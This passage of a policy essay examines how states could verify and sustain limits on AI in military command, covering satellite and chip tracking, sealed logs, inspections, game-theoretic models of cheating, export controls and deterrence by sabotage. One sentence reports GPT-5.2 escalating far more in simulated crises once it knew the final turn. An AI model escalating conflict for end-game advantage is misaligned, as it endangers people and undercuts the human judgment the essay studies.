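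Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that they can use satellites to reliably find data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for comparing AI hardware. These data centres are recognisable by their cooling equipment, because few other buildings of their size have large cooling towers or chillers. But a site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of chillers that hospitals and hotels have, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

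The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study. A program that sorts satellite images found every data centre in the sample above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might manage to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Electricity records are a second clue, because a data centre draws almost the same power day and night, while an office uses much less after dark. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. A foreign inspector would also need the power company's help to see the records.

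Whether satellites are good enough depends on the cap. Proposals for a ban on the largest training runs set the limit anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. If an H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, reaching each cap would take roughly this long:

| Chips at one site | Would satellites find it, if nobody hid it? | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
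|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Probably | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |

A site small enough to escape the satellites would need decades to exceed the loosest cap, but only a month to exceed the strictest. The loosest cap is therefore by far the easiest to check, but it also permits the most powerful models. Developers are learning to train one model across several small sites and to get better models from the same amount of computing, so any fixed cap will become harder to police and less useful.

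Satellites and power records would give inspectors almost no evidence of whether a state was following the two rules on human decisions. They could reveal a very large military data centre, but not a container of 100 chips behind a headquarters.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors could also start at the factory. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced AI chips. Three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could track each new chip from these factories to a registered data centre, and that nobody could currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips.

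Chips that companies have already sold are a harder problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips but has identified the buildings for only 15 percent of them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ways to check that a chip is where its owner says it is. It rates visits as established and highly effective, but intrusive and expensive. Video tours are cheaper but easier to fake. In a newer method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the question and answer take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is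 at most about 1,000 kilometres away. That can show that a chip is not in China, for example, but not which building it is in.

Inspectors can be misled even when they visit a site. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men sent servers to China and showed inspectors dummies with copied serial numbers. To detect this, the inspectors would have had to test whether the machines worked as well as read the labels.

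In November, Congress was considering whether to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence law. The act would require location checks on exported AI chips. The industry's trade association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which need not be random, so a smuggler might know when to prepare.

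These tools suit commercial data centres better than headquarters. A military chip that reported its position would show an enemy where to strike. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk. But missile silos were easy to find anyway, whereas a mobile headquarters depends on staying hidden.

### What were the chips doing?

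An inventory can show that a state owns 10,000 chips, but not whether it uses them to forecast the weather or plan air strikes. Most proposals for checking how a state uses its chips build on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Under Shavit's scheme, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep enough of the training record to show how the model reached that point. An inspector could later rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether the results matched. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

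Inspectors could also compare the amount of computing a data centre did with the amount its declared work needed. Suppose power meters show that all 10,000 chips in a data centre worked for 30 days, a total of 300,000 chip-days. If the declared work needed only 200,000, the host would have to explain the other 100,000. The method is less likely to detect small programs. If the estimate could be wrong by 5 percent, the host could hide 15,000 chip-days, the equivalent of 500 chips running all month. That wouldn't be enough to produce a leading model, but it might be enough to run the software for several headquarters.

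No state would give a rival its models or targeting records, so these schemes rely on cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. If anyone changes the file, its hash changes too, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its hash. A state can therefore hand over a hash today and the file years later, and its rival can confirm that the file has not changed since.

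*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. Simple optical splitters would let the host see exactly what the inspectors received, so neither side would have to trust a chip that the other had made. The inspectors could then pick records at random, and a secure computer would check the originals without showing them to anyone. If the host had falsified one record in 1,000, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were.

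Nobody has yet built the device. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not directly stop the work. The two sides would also need a computer centre they both trusted, where they could check the originals.

Existing AI chips have some security features that could help, but Baker and colleagues doubt that these would hold up against a determined state. They note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of an Intel module with a high security rating. *Verification for International AI Governance* also prefers separate devices, because neither side can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it. It judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five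 years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, it expects the prospects for verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited".

### A sealed log for a headquarters

Hashes could also make an approval rule easier to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that weapons could log their actions, with the military handing over hashes at once and the records much later. A headquarters could do the same, sending its rival one hash each midnight that covers all of that day's approvals. The hash would be the same length whether there had been no approvals or 1,000, so it would not reveal that the army was preparing an attack.

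Suppose the rival may choose 150 approvals at random two years later. If software had sent 2 percent of the orders with no officer involved, and the log recorded this accurately, the sample would include at least one such order about 95 percent of the time. The headquarters could not alter its records afterwards without detection, because the hashes would no longer match.

But a seal only shows that nobody has changed a record since the headquarters sealed it. If the software recorded an approval that no officer gave, the seal would not reveal it. The log would also look the same whether an officer had studied the sensor data for ten minutes or only opened it. And an army could leave some orders out of the log, which inspectors would not notice unless they knew how many there should be. They might compare the log with strikes visible in satellite images, which would work better for large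 explosions than for cyberattacks.

These records would also arrive too late to stop a war. Daley similarly argues that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they have provided "information, not a warning". A sealed log could still deter officers who expected somebody to read it eventually.

A log could also help show that a military data centre was running only declared software. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends research on data centres in containers, which inspectors could examine before the army moved them to undisclosed places. Monitoring devices would stay attached, so inspectors could check the computing without learning where the containers were. This is only a research proposal, and it would not reveal containers the army never declared.

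### Visits to command sites

Managed access is on-site inspection under rules that let the host shield secrets unrelated to the agreement. At a nuclear launch centre, the host might cover the screens, remove classified papers and lead the inspectors along a fixed route to the equipment that passes on the launch order. The inspectors would look for a connection that let a computer send the order by itself. In a conventional headquarters, they might check that officers could open the original sensor data.

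Inspectors have checked missiles for decades, but nobody appears to have tried to inspect the AI in a rival's command centre. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties and found that, in two-party agreements, the states' own inspectors did the checking 95 percent of the time. American and Chinese officers would therefore probably inspect each other's centres, and each side would be suspicious of the other.

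Choosing sites at random lets a small team cover a large network, but only if inspectors can recognise a breach when they see one. Suppose a country has 40 command sites, 4 of which break an approval rule, and inspectors visit 10 at random. They have about a 70 percent chance of visiting at least one of those 4. A missile is easy to recognise, but inspectors in a command centre may see officers at their screens and notice nothing wrong. If they have only a one-in-five chance of recognising the breach at each rule-breaking site they visit, their overall chance of detecting one falls to about 19 percent.

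| Sites visited, out of 40 | Inspectors always recognise a breach | They recognise it one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 19% |
| 20 | 95% | 35% |
| 40 | 100% | 59% |

Ten visits by inspectors who always recognise a breach are worth more than 40 by inspectors who usually miss it. Negotiators would therefore gain more from a rule about something inspectors can recognise, such as the presence of a particular switch, than from arguing at length over the number of visits, as happened in 1963.

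Inspectors can also report a breach where there is none. Suppose they do this at 5 percent of the honest sites they visit. Ten visits in a country that obeys the rule everywhere would then lead to at least one accusation about 40 percent of the time. In the country with four offenders, the figure would be about 49 percent, so an accusation would be very weak evidence that anyone had cheated.

Good inspectors may be hard to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also expect that inspectors will have to revise their methods continually, because AI changes much faster than chemical weapons.

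### Exercises with planted mistakes

Observers could learn more from an exercise than from a visit to a quiet headquarters, which shows the equipment but not how people use it. European states have invited foreign observers to large troop manoeuvres since the Cold War, mainly to show that these are not preparations for an attack. A command exercise would need a different design, because the observers would want to see how officers respond to the software's advice.

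Observers might agree with the host to plant 20 errors among several hundred targets recommended by the software. One could be a school that an old database lists as a barracks. If the host's officers caught 18 of the errors, the observers would know that the officers had the time, information and skill to check the software when they chose to. They would not know whether the same officers would do so in a war, with nobody watching.

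A bad result would prove more than a good one. Officers who caught only 2 errors while foreign inspectors watched would probably do no better in combat, whatever their rules required. The host would have a strong incentive to rehearse to prevent such a result, but the rehearsals would also make its officers more careful.

A nuclear version could use a false missile warning and an invented launch network. It would test whether officers contacted a second source before briefing their leaders. Neither side would have to reveal its real codes or wiring, but the exercise would therefore prove little about the real network. Both kinds of exercise are technically possible in 2026, but neither would help verify a limit on training runs or military computing.

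### The people who would know

Staff could provide some evidence on all four rules. An officer knows whether colleagues read the sensor data, and an engineer knows whether a data centre ran undeclared work. Baker and colleagues include interviews and whistleblower programmes among six layers of verification, and consider them the simplest to start because they need no new technology.

Inspectors would interview staff using an agreed list of narrow questions and compare the answers. A whistleblower programme would rely on people who wanted to report a breach. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has declared, so that they can spot false statements. They also suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, because a person with something to report would not stand out if everyone attended.

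Relying on insiders to report breaches works best when many people know the secret. Suppose each person who knows about a breach has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. If 2,000 people know, someone will almost certainly report it, but if only 20 know, the chance is 18 percent. The American targeting cell of 2003 had roughly 2,000 people, and the Maven cell that matched its performance had roughly 20, so command software that reduces staff also reduces the number of potential witnesses. Training runs may also come to have fewer witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 in 2023, but companies may need fewer people as AI does more of their research.

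The law is a larger obstacle than the technology. An officer who told foreign inspectors about a secret command system would risk a long prison sentence in most countries, and much worse in some. An agreement would have to make such reports legal and protect the officer's family, and few officers in a police state would trust that protection. Relying on these reports could therefore expose more breaches in the more open country, even if both countries cheated equally.

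Intelligence agencies can find witnesses without the host country's permission. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government may be unable to show its evidence without exposing the source, and other countries may not believe an accusation if they can't see the evidence.

### Which limits could states check now?

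The table shows how far each tool could verify compliance with each rule. "Partly" means the tool would produce useful evidence but leave an obvious way to cheat.

| Tool | State in 2026 | Human approval | Nuclear launch | Training runs | Military computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | In use | No | No | Yes, at large sites | Only at large sites |
| Chip inventories | Records and visits in use, location signals new | No | No | Yes, mainly for new chips | Partly |
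| Sealed records | Designs and early trials | Partly | Partly | Yes, after several years' work | Partly, after several years' work |
| Managed access | Proven for missiles, untried for AI in command | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Observed exercises | Proven for troops, untried for AI in command | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Simple to start, but would need new laws | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

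Only a requirement to announce the very largest training runs looks reasonably checkable now. Satellites and ordinary business records would probably reveal a site with 100,000 chips, and its owner would have to explain what it was for. A lower cap, or any rule about what a model learned, would need the sealed records that engineers still have to build and test.

The rule that states can check best would do the least to restrain command systems. An army could announce every large training run, then use a small number of chips to adapt the finished model for targeting. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses, and their methods mostly do not cover it.

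A limit on the computing behind military command would need new technology and a lot of trust. Inspectors might one day show that every declared container ran permitted software. They would still have to find any undeclared containers, which could be as small as a lorry.

Rules about human decisions rest mainly on trust, and better chips or cameras will do little to change that. Inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile, but they have no instrument to measure how much attention an officer pays to a decision. The nuclear rule is somewhat easier to verify than the rule on strikes, because a state could design a launch system with a physical gap that only a person can close. Inspectors who saw the gap would know that the software could not launch a weapon by itself at that site on that day, but they would not know how much the person relied on the software.

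Governments could test how well these tools work before agreeing to any limit. Daley points to an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Many of those methods later became part of the 1996 test ban treaty. American and Chinese researchers have begun to work together on AI verification, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study published in November, examines its possibilities and limits. A joint team could build a mock headquarters, seal its logs, plant a few violations and count how many the inspectors caught, without either military having to reveal secrets.

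## What would make a limit hold, and what could restrain states without one?

Inspectors may need months to discover that an army has begun to skip its checks. A limit can survive that delay if each state would lose more from the agreement ending than it could gain by cheating before it is caught. Otherwise, restraint has to come from somewhere else, such as a state's own rules, its suppliers, control over chips or a rival's threats.

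### Why repeated dealings help

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a state that cheats a careful rival keeps its gain, but real rivals meet again, and the cheated state can stop being careful too. The political scientist Robert Axelrod described an extreme case in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). On quiet stretches of the Western Front in the First World War, British and German units faced each other for months, and many fired at predictable times or aimed to miss. Each side knew the other would answer a real attack. Generals ended these unofficial truces by ordering raids.

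A simple model shows when this kind of restraint is stable. Suppose two states each choose every month between a deliberate command system and a fast one. Each gets a payoff of *R* a month while both are deliberate and *P* while both are fast. A state that secretly switches to a fast system gets *T* a month for the *L* months it takes its rival to find out, after which both are fast. Leaders care less about next month than this one and may doubt that the agreement will last, so they value each month's payoff at *d* times the value of the same payoff a month earlier, where *d* is less than 1.

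Staying deliberate is then worth *R*/(1 – *d*) in total, and cheating is worth [*T*(1 – *d*ᴸ) + *Pd*ᴸ]/(1 – *d*). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if:

*d*ᴸ ≥ (*T* – *R*)/(*T* – *P*)

With the earlier payoffs, *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, so the right-hand side is 0.5. If *d* is 0.9, then 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, so the agreement holds if detecting cheating takes six months but not if it takes seven. Restraint is worth 30 points in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 if the rival needs six months to detect it and 30.9 if the rival needs seven.

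Repeating the game makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each state expects the other to be fast every month, neither gains by being deliberate alone, however long the game lasts.

A known end date would also undermine a limit. In the last month, a cheater has no future cooperation to lose, so both states would cheat. Each can foresee this, so neither has a reason to hold back in the month before, and so on back to the start. GPT-5.2 behaved a little like this in Payne's simulated crises, where it escalated far more when it knew which turn would be the last.

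### Faster progress and decisive leads

The tolerable delay depends heavily on how much a cheater gains and how much the future counts.

| Cheater's monthly payoff (*T*) | Longest tolerable delay if *d* is 0.9 | Longest tolerable delay if *d* is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 15 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 9 | 2 months | 1 month |
| 21 | 1 month | None |

Rapid progress in AI probably moves states down the table, because a month of secret work brings a larger advantage. It may also move them to the right, because an agreement written for today's software could be obsolete in a year. If *T* rose from 5 to 9 and *d* fell from 0.9 to 0.8, the tolerable delay would drop from six months to one. Letting a rival open a sealed log two years later would be too late in every case shown. But a rule against letting software order a nuclear launch might belong in the top row, since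 a state would gain little by breaking it in secret.

Governments also give the future much less weight when war seems close. A government that expects to be fighting next month has little reason to protect an agreement meant to last ten years. If *d* fell to 0.4, restraint would not hold under these payoffs, even with a delay of only one month. An agreement on command systems would therefore be weakest in a crisis, when both sides would most need their officers to check the software.

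A limit is hardest to sustain when a state believes that cheating would give it a decisive lead. If *d* is 0.9 and *T* is above 21, a state will cheat even if its rival finds out within a month. The formula again makes a limit look easier to sustain than it is, because it assumes that the cheater's payoff falls to 1 once its rival responds. A state that expected to win outright would expect to get 5 a month for ever, so patience would make cheating more attractive.

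In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think superintelligence could bring such a lead, and compare its sole owner to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or keep its networks disconnected. A state with a huge advantage in AI therefore still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

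If Fearon is right, the true value of *T* has a ceiling. But Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. A president who wrongly thinks that a rival is about to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike may still attack to prevent it.

### Punishing a violation

No court can make the United States or China obey an arms agreement, so the injured state has to impose the penalty itself. The harshest response is to end the agreement permanently, which hurts both the state that complied and the one that cheated. A milder rule would be to build quickly for a fixed period and then return to restraint.

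The necessary length of punishment grows quickly with the delay in detection. With the original payoffs and *d* at 0.9, two months of racing are enough to deter cheating that is detected after one month. The punishment has to last five months if detection takes three, and 21 months if it takes six. After 21 months, both armies would have rebuilt their habits around the faster software.

Harsh punishments also make mistakes more damaging. If two honest states had an agreement that any accusation would end for good, and inspectors made a false accusation in 2 percent of months, the agreement would last about four years on average. The states would need a way to examine an accusation before acting on it, though a longer review would give a real cheater more time.

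A navy that discovers a rival's secret battleships needs years to build its own, but an army that has kept a fast version of its software in reserve could match a cheater the next day, so cheating would gain less. However, every army would then have the means to cheat already installed, and the next day might be too late if the war began with a surprise attack.

### More states, and unequal ones

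Each additional member makes an agreement more fragile. If each member independently has a 95 percent chance of complying in a given year, the chance that all of them comply is 90 percent with two members and 74 percent with six. Cheating also becomes harder to punish, because the United States could not respond to Russian violations by speeding up its own command systems without also alarming China.

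Fear of a state outside the agreement could also weaken it. If that fear reduced the value of mutual restraint from 3 points to 2, the tolerable delay would fall from six months to two. The London naval treaty of 1930 addressed this problem with an "escalator clause", which let a member build more ships if construction by an outside state threatened its security. A similar clause could help the United States and China agree on a limit without waiting for Russia, although either could then use a third country as an excuse to exceed it.

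A large lead changes the payoffs on both sides. A leader that usually wins the race might value racing at 2.5 points a month instead of 1, which again cuts the tolerable delay to two months. Above 3 points, it would have no reason to sign. To persuade the weaker state to sign, negotiators could offer it something in return or choose a rule for which the lead hardly matters. For example, both armies could keep software out of the nuclear launch order whether or not one of them had better targeting tools.

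### Rules a state sets for itself

A government can also limit its own systems without an agreement. The best-known American example is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons that dates from 2012. The 2023 version requires these weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to undergo realistic testing. Senior officials must approve many of them before development and again before use, but the deputy defence secretary can waive that review for urgent military need.

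The directive gives engineers and officers a rule they can apply now, without a rival's consent. But it does not ban any weapon, and it has little effect on command software, because a program that recommends targets for an officer to approve would not normally need the senior review. A later administration could also rewrite it without asking Congress or telling China, so Chinese planners would be unwise to rely on it.

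Unilateral restraint can still lead other states to follow. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and surface ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and neither leader waited for a treaty or inspectors. Conditions were unusually favourable, since the Soviet Union was collapsing and both governments feared losing control of small, scattered weapons. Today, one government could take a comparable first step by publishing the minimum time its officers must have to examine a nuclear warning.

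### Restraint out of self-interest

An unreliable command system can kill its owner's soldiers or drag its owner into a war, so states have reason to be cautious whatever their rivals do. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and that the test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower. By then Germany had surrendered, so the race that had started the project was over. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a close race would accept a risk of 10 percent or more rather than fall behind.

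Several writers at RAND therefore want to make falling behind less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger to the expectation that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work at least as well as people) will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose to deter conflict by making the systems AI depends on more resilient. Another RAND paper argues that a state that loses the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it manages risks and recovers from failures better than its rival. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances instead of threatening preventive war.

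For a command system, resilience would include spare communication links, separate access to sensor data, and staff who can still plan a battle when the software fails. These help an army even if its rival races ahead, and they don't help it destroy the rival's missiles. They also give the rival less to gain from a surprise attack, so they may be the easiest way to reduce the fear behind the race. But they do little to protect foreigners from the software's mistakes.

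### Can a supplier say no?

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 tested whether a company could impose a limit that governments had not. In January, Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts should permit "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates that follow, taken from a court opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept such a term within three days, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. Hegseth declared the use of its Claude models a supply-chain risk on 3 March. On 6 March, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

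Claude was part of Maven, so the order affected a working command system. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Maven had switched months earlier and that its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had replaced Claude completely, with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Both men had reason to describe the change as smooth, and Stan cites no independent measure of its effect, but nobody has reported that Maven stopped working.

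American courts have disagreed about the government's punishment of Anthropic. In August a federal judge in San Francisco called one designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under another law. The majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant one.

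Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not require the Pentagon to use Claude. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that the August ruling left the department free to choose another supplier. A supplier's limit therefore holds only if every capable supplier imposes it. If five companies each independently had an 80 percent chance of refusing a use, all five would refuse only about a third of the time. The developer of an open-weight model cannot refuse once the military has a copy.

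Anthropic's two restrictions, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, would not have affected most command software, but the company's refusal delayed the Pentagon and made the terms of secret work a public issue. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and a model's developer is in a good position to judge that. The Pentagon's best reply is that elected governments should set the rules of war, and that a commander can't depend on a tool whose maker may object during a battle.

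In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to be recognisably different from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that inspectors could verify. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from large markets. The cartel could stop one supplier from undercutting the rest. But the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for new models works against this separation, because it leaves little time to make a distinct military version.

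### Controlling the chips

The United States also tries to slow China by restricting its access to advanced chips. On 15 November the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule to stop Chinese firms getting round these restrictions by renting computing power abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

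These controls don't depend on China's promises, and the United States can enforce them against its own exporters. They may slow the training of China's best models, some of which the PLA uses. But they restrain only one side, and they are a poor way to limit command software directly, because a few hundred chips could serve a large headquarters and China already has far more than that.

The controls' effect on the race depends on what the United States does with its lead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader far ahead can take more safety precautions than one barely ahead, so controls that widen the gap could give American engineers more time for tests. Hegseth's deadlines suggest that the Pentagon plans to use that time to move further ahead. Chinese leaders may conclude that an agreement would lock in a disadvantage that Washington is deliberately increasing. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile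 truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new curbs as a threat to the fragile improvement in relations.

Export controls could support an agreement if Washington were willing to relax them. It might offer China licences for civilian data centres in exchange for inspections there, and withdraw the licences after a violation. China, as the weaker state, would then have a reason to accept a limit, and the United States could penalise a violation without racing. The Treasury Department helped to write the November rule and its secretary leads the AI talks with China, so one official could in principle negotiate both. Neither government has announced such an offer.

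### Restraint through threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, who founded the company Scale AI, think states will restrain one another by threatening sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build superintelligence and dominate the rest, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

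- spying on the developers
- secretly corrupting the model or its training data
- openly attacking the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons
- bombing the data centre
- threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI

They argue that a state could not easily escape the threat. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and spies could still get in. To keep the threats from causing a war, they want states to explain in advance what would provoke each response, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. This approach is attractive because states need no treaty to begin, and a state worried about sabotage has a reason to let inspectors in.

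In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the main criticisms of using threats of sabotage to deter AI projects. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues object that a state loses its project whether it gives up or is attacked, so it may as well try. If success is worth 10 points, giving up is worth 0, and a sabotaged project costs 2 in wasted money, the state should go ahead unless it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 83 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats would still be useful, because they would push the state towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection.

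Other critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any state could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are only months apart. David Abecassis warns that AI systems that design their own successors might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. They accept that poor information could lead to a mistaken attack, but attribute that danger to the race itself and think clearer communication would reduce it.

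Their answer is convincing only if both states remain exposed to spying and sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability requires that each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if developers protected their projects against hackers and spies, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

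Sabotage is even less suitable against command systems than against superintelligence. The software runs on relatively few chips at many sites, so there is no single project to disable. An attack on a headquarters' network would also look like the start of a war, and perhaps like an attempt to blind nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend "carefully integrating AI into command and control" as part of a competitive military, and they do not propose to deter military AI in general. Their plan would therefore let the race to build AI-enabled command centres continue.

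### The case for winning first

Supporters of trying to win the race base their case on the danger of losing a war. An agreement protects a state only if that state can detect cheating in time, and inspectors have no reliable way to detect most changes in command software. A state that complied might not learn that its rival had cheated until the first day of fighting. The rival's advantage may be very large. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours.

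A clear lead does not depend on a rival's honesty. It may prevent war, since a government that expects to lose is less likely to attack, and it could give the leader more time for testing. Sarah Kreps adds that the most dangerous period may be a long one in which no state knows what its rivals can do. A faster and more open race would shorten that period.

This argument is strongest if the lead is large, lasting and visible. A lead in command systems would probably be none of these, since Bresnick and his colleagues expect any lead to be short and armies hide what their software can do. An obvious lead might provoke an attack instead of deterring one. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause as unrealistic, but they also reject a bid for monopoly, because China would not wait quietly for the United States to achieve it. Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as on speed, and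 the two militaries have shown very little openness.

### The case for early limits

The best argument for acting early is that states can limit a technology most easily before they depend on it, as they could have done with multiple warheads before those entered service. Governments that do not yet know who will be ahead can also accept a rule without feeling singled out, and cheating in secret brings less advantage at that stage. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection as Kreps that competition already leads companies to cut corners, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable. Sankar's figures suggest the same danger in a headquarters, since one person planning 1,000 strikes in four hours would have about 14 seconds for each.

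Hendrycks and colleagues object that militaries want the capabilities a pause would forbid, and that without verification each side would assume the other was continuing in secret. This is a serious objection to a general halt in AI development or a strict limit on targeting software. It applies much less to a narrow rule that generals have little desire to break, such as keeping software out of the order to launch nuclear weapons.

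Early rules can be badly drafted, as the first bans on poison gas were, but governments can correct a bad rule more easily than they can retrain an army that has forgotten how to work without the software. They could review the rule every two years and let it continue unless one of them objected. A fixed expiry date would be riskier, because each state would have less to lose by cheating as the date approached.
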